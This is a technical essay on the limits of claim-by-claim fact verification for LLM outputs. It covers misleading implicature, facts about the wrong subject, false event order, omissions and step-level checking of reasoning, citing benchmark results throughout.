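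- The text asserted something that the splitter dropped, such as an order of events, a cause, a person's identity or the scope of a statement.
- The text implied something without asserting it, so no claim contains it.
- The verifier found each claim probably true, but a long list of probably true claims may well include a false one.

### The preface paradox

In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described what is now known as the preface paradox, a puzzle about merely probable claims. An author has checked every statement in a new book and has good reason to believe each one. The author also knows that carefully checked books usually contain mistakes, and so has good reason to believe that at least one statement is false. These beliefs can't all be true.

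Avoiding the contradiction means giving up one of two plausible principles. The first is that it is reasonable to believe anything probable enough. The second is that anyone who believes A and believes B should also believe "A and B". For checking documents, it makes sense to give up the second. If a verifier is 99% sure of each of 100 claims and errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only 37%. A reviewer can therefore approve every claim and still refuse to vouch for the report, without being inconsistent.

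The error in such a report is an ordinary false claim that a more accurate verifier might find. Cross-claim errors, by contrast, remain even if every verdict is certain and correct.

### What a text asserts and what it only implies

According to the last sentence of the bridge report, the bridge reopened in June *after* a £2 million repair. A splitter could turn this into "The bridge reopened in June" and "The repair cost £2 million", which leaves out the order of events. If the repair had taken place in July, the sentence would be false but both claims would still be true.

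The report doesn't state that the inspection led to the closure. Readers infer it because the closure comes next. One way to tell whether a report states something or only implies it is to add a correction and see whether the text contradicts itself. "It was closed to lorries, as it had been since January" fits the rest of the report, so the report only implied the wrong order. "It reopened in June after a repair that took place in July" is a contradiction, because "after" states the order. A careful splitter can keep the word "after", but it can't extract a claim about the cause of the closure, because the report doesn't make one.

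*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers assume that the fight came first, and often that it caused the decision. Linguists call this kind of inference conjunction buttressing. In formal logic, "A and B" means the same as "B and A", so a checker that translates sentences into logic would accept the sentence even if John had decided before the fight.

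Other logical steps can mislead too. "Tariffs for France will go up 10%" logically implies "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%." Most people would take the second statement to mean that lower interest rates would prevent the increase.

Chan and colleagues propose "claim expansion" to catch such cases. A language model lists what readers are likely to infer from a claim, and the checker verifies those inferences as well. The claim's score is the share of inferences that the evidence supports. Chan and colleagues did not test the idea, and they warn that the model could invent inferences that no reader would make.

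There is some evidence that current models can do the first part of this, which is to work out what readers would conclude. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026) collected 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had investigated. It defined a message as misleading if it encourages a belief that the evidence doesn't warrant, whether or not its statements are true. Given only each message and a short description of its context, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to write down what readers would conclude. Their answers fully matched the reference in 97% and 91% of cases, respectively.

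The task was easier than it sounds because the description sometimes revealed the answer. For example, the description of a governor's post about credit card debt mentioned that he had linked the figure to "Bidenomics". The models were much worse at identifying how a message misled, or whether it misled at all. For the category "not misleading", Claude Fable 5 had an F1 of 0.39 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.18, although only 63 messages had that label. These low scores are understandable because the models had no evidence to consult. For the bridge report, a model could probably list "the inspection led to the closure" as a likely inference, but it would need the record to learn that the inference is false.

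Unsupported inference was also the most common way of misleading in Yi's data. It accounted for 25% of the messages with an identified mechanism, compared with 16% for fabricated or altered content. Most of the messages came from politicians and social media, so the proportions may be quite different in reports written by models.

### Real facts about the wrong subject

A text can also mislead by merging facts about different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography that gives Dick Hanley's birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football coach. Each fact has support somewhere in Wikipedia, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

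Their alternative, D-FActScore, works in three steps:

1. Group the facts that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
2. Find the Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
3. Check every fact in the group against that page only.

The score is still the share of supported facts. If the swimmer's page is the best match for the Hanley biography, the date of death now counts as an error. The unit is still the single claim, so an editor can see which fact is wrong, but the group determines which evidence each claim is checked against.

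To test the metric, the researchers picked 500 names from Wikipedia that several people share, with an average of 4.6 people per name. They gave each model five short passages about a name and asked for a biography. Annotators then scored 100 texts from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would think the text describes | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
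| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person, while Llama mixed the people into one biography. Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee attribute this to Llama copying sentences from the passages, which keeps each fact accurate but doesn't separate the people.

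An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as people did, but it measured a gap of only 9 points for Llama, compared with people's 16. Grouping facts by person helps only with mistaken identity. Chiang and Lee point out that it would miss the error in a sentence claiming that Tokyo has 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain.

Those models are now old, but recent ones still attach real facts to the wrong subject. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied research papers written by AI agents, including agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5. They checked 256 numbers from 18 papers against the files the agents had produced. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

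One paper claims that an encoder achieved a result of 0.1000. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, and the best match is a configuration setting. The whole claim is false, so a verifier can catch the error by checking the claim against the right experiment. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would miss it. Such a program accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

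The researchers' own checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers and certifies the original only if it matches better than all of them. Of the 85 numbers it certified, annotators could trace 78 to the right source. But it certified only about a quarter of the genuine results, and most of the rest were traceable too. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to look further, not evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, confirmed more of the traceable numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

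### True events in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether checkers notice when true events appear in the wrong order. In one example, Mike is violent before he and Amy break up and before she goes out with John. If the outing is placed first, it seems to have provoked the violence.

The MontageLie benchmark starts from 1,303 book passages and television transcripts, each with an accurate summary. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new story by adding one event at a time, and was told that each new event happened after everything already in the text. The resulting stories sometimes state the false order and sometimes only imply it.

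The researchers controlled the difficulty by varying how many pairs of events were in the wrong order. In the easiest stories, 80% to 90% of all pairs were inverted, and in the hardest, only 5% to 15% were. Annotators read 200 of the stories and found that nearly all had a different meaning from the original, although the events themselves were intact.

The table shows how well several checkers distinguished the accurate summaries from the shuffled stories. The figures are AUCs in percent, so guessing would give 50. GPT-4o-mini did the checking in every row except AlignScore's.

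| Checker | Easiest | Hardest | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (atomic claims) | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore (sentences) | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Whole text in one judgement | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore (claims and their order) | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

A better verifier wouldn't help FActScore much. Both versions contain the same events, so if the splitter drops their order, even a perfect verifier has to give both versions the same score. Judging the whole text leaves room for improvement, and current models would probably do better at it than GPT-4o-mini.

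DoveScore, the researchers' own method, adds a check of the order. It splits the text into events and descriptive facts, and verifies each one. It then sorts the correct events twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the text under review. The final score is

α × E × O + (1 − α) × D,

where E is the share of events that are correct, D is the share of descriptive facts that are correct, and α is the share of all facts that are events. O is 1 minus the share of event pairs that are inverted.

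The bridge report has four events (inspection, discovery of the cracks, closure, reopening) and one descriptive fact, the cost. All five are correct, so E and D are 1 and α is 0.8. But the report puts the closure after the inspection and the discovery, when it should come before both. Two of the six pairs of events are therefore in the wrong order, and O is 0.67. The score is 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2, or 0.73, whereas the FActScore would be 1.

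This assumes that the sorting step treats the order of sentences as the order of events, which can be wrong because an accurate summary can begin with the ending and then go back to earlier events.

DoveScore beat the best earlier piecewise method by more than 8 points. But it was only 1 point better than having the same model judge the whole text, and slightly worse on the hardest stories, so checking the order mostly recovered what splitting the text had lost.

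Part of the difficulty may be that O counts every inversion equally. In a story with ten events, one inverted pair lowers O by only 1/45, or about 2%, even if that pair changes who started the fight. A list of the inverted pairs would be more useful to an editor than their share of all pairs.

### When a claim states the relation

Each relation between claims can be written as a claim of its own, such as "The inspection led to the closure", so that the verifier can check it directly. However, judging a relation can be harder than judging a fact.

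Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Verification Fails*, using scientific claims whose most prominent part is true but which misstate how several pieces of evidence fit together. An invented example is "Patients on the drug improved by 10 points, more than those on the placebo", when the placebo group improved by 12. The 10-point improvement is easy to confirm, and a verifier that stops there will accept the claim.

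The researchers created such claims from true ones about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. For each true claim, GPT-5-mini drew up a graph of five observations, three statements that combine observations, and three conclusions that combine those statements. It then corrupted one of the statements or conclusions, for instance by overgeneralizing it, and left all five observations intact. People removed ambiguous cases, which left about 200 false claims of each kind.

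All eight commercial models in the main test caught fewer of these claims than ordinary false claims, on all three kinds of evidence. These are the results for charts:

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Claims with a false relation rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 78.9% | 87.8% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.4% | 84.5% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |
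| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 59.2% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.3% | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.6% | 91.1% | 85.9% |

GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models score best in the last column, but they also rejected almost half of the true claims. Averaging the first and last columns puts every model except GPT-4o-mini between 68% and 76%, so most of the apparent difference in skill comes from how readily each model rejects claims.

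Changing the instructions for Gemini 3.0 Flash gave the same result. Some prompts told it to accept anything the evidence didn't contradict, and others to accept only what the evidence fully supported. Two of the prompts also made it list the sub-claims first. The stricter prompts caught more false relations but rejected more true claims. Listing the sub-claims only made the model stricter under a strict prompt and more lenient under a lenient one. No prompt made it better at telling true claims from false ones.

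In another experiment, the researchers gave the models a list of the relevant observations. This made no consistent difference, so the models had not simply overlooked the facts. Explaining how the observations combined helped somewhat. When the models also received the correct conclusions, they caught nearly all the false claims about trials and tables, though not about charts.

*Composition Collapse* (2026), by Yu, Xing and colleagues, describes a similar weakness in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. With all the facts in its prompt, the model answered every sub-question correctly in 36 cases but got the main question wrong in 32 of them. In a related test of similarly small models, step-by-step reasoning cut these failures by a factor of three to five, so models that reason at length before answering should have less trouble.

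Models in late 2026 are stronger than any that Liu and colleagues tested and may well judge relations better. But anyone who adds relation checks to a procedure should measure how many true relations the verifier rejects, because a high catch rate may only mean that the verifier is strict.

### Ways to check relations, and their cost

The improvement that takes the least computation is to keep the relations that the text asserts. The splitting prompt in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) includes a step that restores missing relations of time, cause and comparison. For the bridge report, it should produce "The bridge reopened in June after a repair" without extra model calls. If the step also adds relations that the text only implies, the output should label them as implied so that reviewers don't search for a sentence that states them.

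Another option is to decide in advance which relations matter. GAMUT, a benchmark by Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), grades answers against lists of human-verified facts. Some questions are about a process, such as how an everyday object got its modern form. An answer can get every step right but put the steps in the wrong order, so the list has one check for each step and another for the sequence. Other checks cover comparisons between two things or a pattern across several items. This adds only a few checks per answer, but somebody has to know the correct answer beforehand.

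Without such a list, a checker could compare every claim with every other, but the number of comparisons grows quickly because n claims have n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The bridge report's 5 claims have 10 pairs, while 100 claims have 4,950 and 300 have 44,850. False alarms increase in proportion to the number of pairs. If the checker wrongly flags one correct pair in a thousand, it will raise about five false alarms on a flawless report with 100 claims.

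| Check on a report with 100 claims | Comparisons or calls |
|---|---|
| Every pair of claims | 4,950 |
| Pairs within ten topics of ten claims each | 450 |
| Each claim and the next one | 99 |
| Sorting the events in the source and in the report | 2 |
| One pass over the whole report | 1 |

Comparing only neighbouring claims would be enough for the bridge report, where adjacent sentences create the misleading impression, but it would miss a conclusion on page 20 that depends on a figure from page 3. Grouping claims by topic could catch that if both end up in the same group. Sorting takes little computation because a model can arrange a whole list of events in one call. Zheng and colleagues chose it over pairwise comparison for this reason, and they acknowledge that it may be less accurate.

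Many systems check pairs of claims for contradictions, but true claims never contradict one another, so this check can't find anything wrong with the bridge report. It is useful for finding ordinary false claims because it needs no outside evidence. To find the misleading order, the checker has to identify what a reader would infer from the two claims together and compare that inference with the record.

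Pairwise checks don't find every contradiction either. Suppose a report puts the inspection before the closure, the closure before the repair, and the repair before the inspection. Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three.

A pass over the whole document can find such cases. *TVIR* (2026) includes rules for checking research reports this way for contradictions, such as results that make success unlikely followed by a conclusion that calls it almost certain. It counts all statements that conflict over the same fact as one issue, so repeating an error doesn't inflate the total.

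Hu and colleagues found that verifiers become less accurate on long texts, which is the weakness of a single pass. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches. Its system turns each report into a graph of claims, conditions and the links of support between them, with references to the original passages. A model uses the graphs to compare two reports on the same question, and looks up outside evidence only for claims that could change its judgement. It compares readability using the full texts. The system's choice matched people's preference for 69 of 80 pairs of reports, but these choices were about overall quality, so the system might still miss many misleading links.

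For most reports, a verifier can reasonably check the claims first, then read the whole text once to list what a reader would conclude about the order of events, their causes, and who or what each fact concerns. The verifier can then check those conclusions against the evidence, including any that no sentence states. For the bridge report, this takes one extra reading and perhaps three or four extra checks.

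## Omissions: what no part of the output can show

Checking what the bridge report implies can reveal the misleading order, but it may not reveal that one of the two cracks was rated urgent. The report never mentions that rating, so the verifier has nothing to mark as wrong, whether the unit is a word, a sentence, a claim or the whole document.

An omission is information that the output should contain but doesn't. To find one, the verifier needs a list of what should be there, and that list must come from outside the output. It can come from the source, a reference answer, a rubric (a written list of what a good answer must include) or the question. If the question asks when the bridge reopened and what the repair cost, the verifier can tell without the record that an answer with no cost is incomplete.

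When a source exists, the verifier can split the source into facts instead of splitting the output, and look for each fact in the output. This is called reference-side decomposition. For the bridge report it gives:

| Fact in the record | In the report? |
|---|---|
| The bridge closed to lorries | Yes |
| The closure began in January 2024 | No |
| The closure followed a collision | No |
| An inspection took place in March 2024 | Yes |
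| It found two cracks in the north girder | Yes |
| One of the cracks had an urgent rating | No |
| A repair cost £2 million | Yes |
| The bridge reopened in June | Yes |

All the report's claims are true, but it covers only five of the eight facts. Restoring the two missing facts about the closure would also correct the misleading order.

### When leaving something out is an error

Every summary leaves things out, so a missing fact isn't necessarily a fault. If the record also named the inspectors, a summary could permissibly omit their names, because hardly any reader would miss them. Leaving out the urgent rating is a material omission for an engineer, who would act differently on learning of it. A haulage company that only wants to know when its lorries could cross may not need the rating, but it does need the January date.

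A half-truth is a true statement that gives a false impression because of what it leaves out. Suppose the second crack had a minor rating and the report read "The inspection found cracks in the north girder, one of them minor." Most readers would conclude that the damage wasn't serious. The original report is a borderline case, because readers who expect any report to mention an urgent defect will conclude that there was none, while others won't know whether there was one.

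Human fact-checkers already take omissions into account. *MPCG* (2025) lists the labels used by the American site PolitiFact, which calls a statement "True" only if nothing significant is missing. "Half True" includes statements that leave out important details, and "Barely True" covers those that ignore critical facts.

In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for half-truths in news previews made up of a headline and a picture. A model writes down what a reader would understand from the preview alone, and then from the full article. The preview counts as misleading if the missing context substantially changes what the event seems to be or to imply. The researchers collected 6,000 previews that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 labelled the same way, so the set contains few doubtful cases.

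Even so, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that could see both the preview and the article, recognised only 42% of the misleading previews, compared with 95% of the harmless ones. A version with 235 billion parameters recognised 76% and 96%. After being trained to compare the two interpretations, the small model recognised 88% of the misleading previews and 84% of the harmless ones. The researchers also had models correct the headlines by adding at most three words. In the bridge report, adding "one rated urgent" would be enough.

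The task is even harder without the article. The models Yi tested had particular trouble identifying how a message misled when the answer depended on omitted information.

### Gaps are harder to notice than additions

A model can miss omissions even when it has the source. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave models both versions and asked for the missing lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, reached an average F1 of 70%. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, the three models they tested found nearly all of them in poems and scored at least 86% on code.

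Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by about 36% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which looks up relevant parts of the input, has nothing to look up where text is missing.

Newer models do better, but not on everything. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports a rerun with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored about 99% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code changes it scored only 23% or 45%, depending on how the researchers had rebuilt the test. It listed 13 to 26 lines per example as missing, when on average fewer than four were.

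### Five hundred pairs of clinical notes

A report rarely copies its source line by line, so the verifier has to compare meanings. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this comparison on notes of medical consultations, which AI products now draft for doctors. The researchers work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they designed one of the two methods they recommend.

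Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in AI-drafted medical notes in three earlier audits that Fox and colleagues cite. *IatroBench* (2026) scored medical answers from six models and found that, for every model, missing content did more harm on average than wrong content.

Each of the benchmark's 500 pairs has a clean note and a copy with one planted error. The error is a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. The researchers couldn't use clinicians' existing notes as the clean versions because all 98 they audited differed materially from the transcript. Instead, a model listed the facts in each transcript, other models checked the list, and the researchers repaired the notes to match. Facts were also difficult to remove, since about a third appeared in several places, and 44% of the attempts to remove every trace of one failed a later check.

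The main experiment compared eight designs for a judge, meaning a model that reads the transcript and the note and looks for errors. The designs combined three choices:

- The judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing.
- It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- The researchers asked it once, or eight times and combined the answers.

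The metric was how often a judge scored the flawed note below its clean version, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

In practice a judge sees a single note, without a clean version to compare it with. In that setting, the best design that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones. Judges that looked for gaps and answered yes or no flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones.

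Explicitly telling another judge to report omissions raised its detection rate from 13% to 26%, but it flagged 12% of clean notes, above the researchers' limit of 10% for practical use. Asking eight times slightly improved the comparison of pairs but did not make single-note detection usable. An automatic search for better prompts produced no gain on notes set aside for the final test.

### Checking the transcript's facts one by one

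Two methods worked better, and both replace the question "is anything missing?" with a list of specific questions. One is a pipeline with several stages:

1. A model lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 of them, without seeing the note.
2. Another call removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by clinical severity.
3. The judge looks for each fact in the note.
4. The pipeline flags the note if a critical fact is missing.

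The other method is a single prompt with instructions to list the facts and check each one. The automatic search produced this prompt, but the prompt was of little use until the researchers let the model reason.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Notes with a critical omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
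| Single prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% | $0.05 |

The single prompt catches more omissions at about a tenth of the cost, but it returns only a score. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can look for it directly.

Neither method can certify that a note is complete. Suppose 30 of 100 notes have an omission. At the rates in the table, the single prompt would flag about 11 of those 30 and 4 of the other 70. Of the 85 notes that passed, about 19 (22%) would still have an omission, compared with 30% before the check.

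Much of the improvement came from changing the unit of verification. On a subset of the notes, giving an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised its success at comparing pairs from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a verdict on each fact from a similar list raised it to 0.79. Letting the ordinary judge reason at length without the list raised it to 0.67.

The rule for combining the results for individual facts also mattered. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact in about 38 hardly changes the share. On the same subset, flagging a note when any critical fact was missing caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while flagging it when its share of facts fell below a cut-off caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

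Both methods missed nearly all omissions in which the main statement of a fact was gone but the note still mentioned it elsewhere. Of 57 such cases, the pipeline caught none and the single prompt caught four. Some of these omissions are arguably permissible, since a careful reader could still find the fact. But the remaining mention was usually under a different heading, where a doctor in a hurry might not look.

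The pipeline was also poor at detecting additions and alterations, scoring 0.66 on those pairs. An invented fact doesn't remove anything from the list, so a completeness check can't replace a check of the output's claims.

The pipeline resembles the way the researchers built the benchmark, which may have inflated its results. However, a cruder fact-by-fact checker with its own prompts and lists did about as well at comparing pairs. The only clinician who assessed the judges' outputs was one of the researchers. The results also depend on the model. A Gemini judge had the same weakness with omissions, but one of its plain designs caught about a fifth of the notes with an omission while flagging fewer than 4% of clean ones. The eight designs ran without extended reasoning, so current models may need less help than these results suggest.

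On 261 notes from commercial products, the pipeline flagged 22% of those an earlier review had cleared, and the single prompt flagged 44%. Some of those flags may mark omissions that the review missed, but anyone using either method would have to retune its threshold on their own notes.

### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

Zhang compared the two directions of splitting more directly. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. One design split the candidate into claims, another split the reference, and a third split both. A fourth judged the candidate as a whole, with a rubric that mentioned completeness.

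The clearest differences were on ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings. For each of 200 questions, one candidate was an exact copy of the reference and the other contained only half of the short answers. These are the shares of correct verdicts:

| Judge | Split the candidate | Judge it whole | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
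| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.81 | – | – |

GPT-4.1 recognised 87% of the half-answers as partial when it split the reference, but only 16% when it split the candidate. Splitting the reference took 28% to 29% more tokens than judging the answer whole. Splitting both took over 70% more and was less accurate than splitting the reference alone. In a smaller test, telling Opus 4.6 to consider completeness while it split the candidate made no difference.

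Splitting the answer worked at least as well as judging it whole on questions about common misconceptions, where the wrong answers contradict the reference. On questions that ask for a list, judging the answer whole was almost always correct and used fewer tokens than any method of splitting it.

The ASQA labels favour splitting the reference, because Zhang defined a partial answer as one missing half of the reference, which is almost exactly what that design checks. An answer that omits half of the reference can still be good enough. One candidate gave the date when the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, while the reference also covered its passage. Its label was "partially supported", but Zhang considered it fully supported.

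Zhang relabelled 60 candidates by hand and disagreed with nine of the original labels, always in this direction. With the new labels, splitting the candidate came first and splitting the reference came last for all three judges tested with every design. The gaps were only three or four answers out of 60, and one person did all the labelling. Still, the reversal shows that a verifier who treats every fact in a reference as required will report permissible omissions as errors.

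### Recall for long answers

Unlike the recall in F1@K, which counts any supported claim, newer measures compare the answer with a list of specific facts. Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, define recall as

R = (number of listed facts that the answer covers) / (number of listed facts).

A fact counts as covered if one claim in the answer, or several together, imply it. To avoid comparing every fact with every claim, the system first looks for claims with similar wording and has a model check whether they imply the fact. If they don't, it looks for claims with a similar meaning and checks again. In one example, an answer about European film directors covers Federico Fellini by calling him "Il Maestro". The answer mentions Jean-Luc Godard only as an inspiration for somebody else, so it doesn't cover him.

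This formula gives every fact equal weight. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic. They rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them into a weight w. Weighted recall is then

(sum of w over the covered facts) / (sum of w over all listed facts).

Suppose the urgent rating has a weight of 1 and the other seven facts in the bridge record each have a weight of 0.5. A report that left out only the rating would have an ordinary recall of 88% and a weighted recall of 78%. Either figure could look acceptable to an engineer who doesn't know which fact is missing, so a better rule for that engineer is to fail any report that lacks a critical fact.

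Jafari and colleagues build the list by searching for documents on the question and extracting their facts, so they don't need a ready-made reference. They conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall, but their figures support this only in part. On LongFact, a set of questions on many subjects, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. On biographies, precision was only 6% to 14%, probably more because few documents were retrieved than because the models made errors.

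Long answers can also raise recall simply by including more claims. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the highest recall (44%) and the lowest precision (29%), and it made about eight claims for every fact on the list. GPT-4o-mini reached almost the same recall with about five claims per fact.

### Open-ended reports

Somebody who asks for a report on the state of Britain's bridges has no record or model answer to compare it with. They can infer some headings from the question, such as safety and cost, but not that one bridge has an urgent crack. Searching for sources, as Jafari and colleagues do, can find such facts if they are public and the search is broad enough.

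Other reports on the same subject can also show what a text omits. *Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes an article about a violent crackdown on unarmed protesters. Other reports revealed that only two officers were on duty and that the protesters had tried to storm government buildings. The paper's system retrieves earlier articles on the same event, compares each with every sentence of the article under review, and has a model write down any fact the sentence lacks. A classifier then uses these notes to decide whether the article is misinformation.

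In *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also compare an article with earlier coverage, but they ask the model why the writer might have left a fact out, since the reason may be ordinary summarising or an attempt to shift blame. Li and colleagues' system improved F1 by under three points over the best earlier method that considered omissions. Both studies scored the final verdict on the article, so the gains don't show how often the systems found the right missing fact. Neither system can find a fact that all the other reports also leave out.

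A model can also write the list from its own knowledge, but that list may have omissions too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models short lists of words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The largest model in their main series, Qwen2.5-72B, had an F1 of 0.77 when it judged the words one at a time, but 0.48 when it listed all the words that fit. When models reviewed finished lists, they detected planted extra entries six to seven times as often as planted gaps.

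Most of those models were old and had to answer without reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's gap practically disappeared on the word task, but a short rule settles every case in that task, and no such rule determines what belongs in a report on bridges. A reviewer can test a checklist by deleting a few important facts from a good report and seeing whether the checklist reveals the omissions, though this only tests for facts the reviewer already knows.

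### Who decides what is important

Models don't reliably agree on which facts matter. Fox and colleagues had two models grade the severity of the same medical details, and the models' grades agreed with a kappa of only 0.18. With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of details.

Models can agree on a grade and still be wrong. The physician on the research team regraded ten facts that the pipeline had labeled critical and at first agreed on only one. After a second look with more context, the physician agreed on six. The physician considered all ten clinically material, so the disagreement was about how important they were.

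The engineer and the haulage company need different lists, so whoever will act on a report should write down, before reading it, the facts whose omission would change their decision. A model can add candidates from the sources, but it shouldn't see the report first, because the report's selection could shape the list. The verdict should include the list so that the engineer can see whether anybody looked for the crack ratings.

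## Steps, stretches and whole arguments in long reasoning

A list of required facts is much less useful for checking a long calculation or proof, because a source rarely contains the intermediate lines. The verifier instead has to judge whether each line follows from the earlier ones.

A step is valid if it follows from the steps it relies on. A valid step can still be false if it relies on a false one. A step can also be true without following from anything before it. But if the starting points are true and every step is valid, the conclusion must be true, so a verifier can confirm an answer without knowing it in advance.

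### A sign error in line 3

Suppose a model has to find x in the equation 10 − 2(x − 3) = 4 and writes:

1. 10 − 2(x − 3) = 4
2. −2(x − 3) = −6
3. −2x − 6 = −6
4. −2x = 0
5. x = 0

Line 3 should be −2x + 6 = −6, which leads to the correct answer, x = 6. Lines 4 and 5 are valid steps and are false only because line 3 is false.

Now suppose another model makes the same mistake in line 3 and then a second one, moving the −6 to the other side without changing its sign. Its line 4 is −2x = −12 and its line 5 is x = 6, so the two errors cancel out. Here are four ways to judge the two solutions:

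| What receives the verdict | One error, answer x = 0 | Two errors, answer x = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer | Wrong | Right |
| Each line alone, tested with x = 6 | Lines 3, 4 and 5 wrong | Line 3 wrong |
| Each line, given the line before it | Line 3 wrong | Lines 3 and 4 wrong |
| The first error | Line 3 | Line 3 |

Checking the final answer takes a single comparison, but the second solution passes. A verifier can judge each line alone only if it already knows that x is 6, and it will then approve line 4 of the second solution, which is true but doesn't follow from line 3. Judging each line by its premises (the earlier lines it relies on) finds exactly the lines where the model made a mistake. Stopping at the first error takes less work but leaves the second mistake unreported. The choice also affects the error rate, because 60% of the lines in the first solution are false but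 only 20% are invalid.

Correct answers with faulty reasoning are fairly common. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) examined 674,000 mathematical solutions from a training dataset whose creators had checked only the final answers. They ran a verifier eight times on each solution, and in 53,700 cases at least six runs reported an error. Experts read 50 of these and found a real problem in 44, which suggests that at least 7% of the dataset is flawed.

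### Process reward models and the length of a step

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues introduced outcome reward models, which learn from solutions labelled correct or incorrect and give each complete solution one score. Process reward models, which go back to work by Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023, score the individual steps instead. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, credit both with showing that rewarding intermediate steps can stabilise training and improve the final results. Step scores can also guide a model as it solves a problem, by showing which of several partial solutions to continue.

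Labelling steps by hand is expensive. Some researchers therefore have a model continue from each step many times and label the step by how often the model reaches the right answer, but Wu and colleagues warn that these labels are noisy. In the example, a model that continued from line 3 might fix the slip and still reach x = 6, which would make line 3 look correct.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a step. By convention, it is often the text between two blank lines, which is rather arbitrary because one model may put five lines of algebra in a single paragraph and another may separate them. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a verifier needs to check every such step. With one process reward model, more than half of the scores two steps apart differed by less than 1% of the score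 range. The extra checks may still be useful, since consecutive correct steps should get similar scores and the purpose of checking each one is to detect a drop in score when a step is wrong.

Their method, VG-Search, has a parameter g for the number of steps between checks. It repeats three operations until the solutions are complete:

1. The verifier scores all the partial solutions and keeps the best B₁.
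2. The model extends each of these by g − 1 steps without a check.
3. The model writes B₂ alternative versions of the next step for each.

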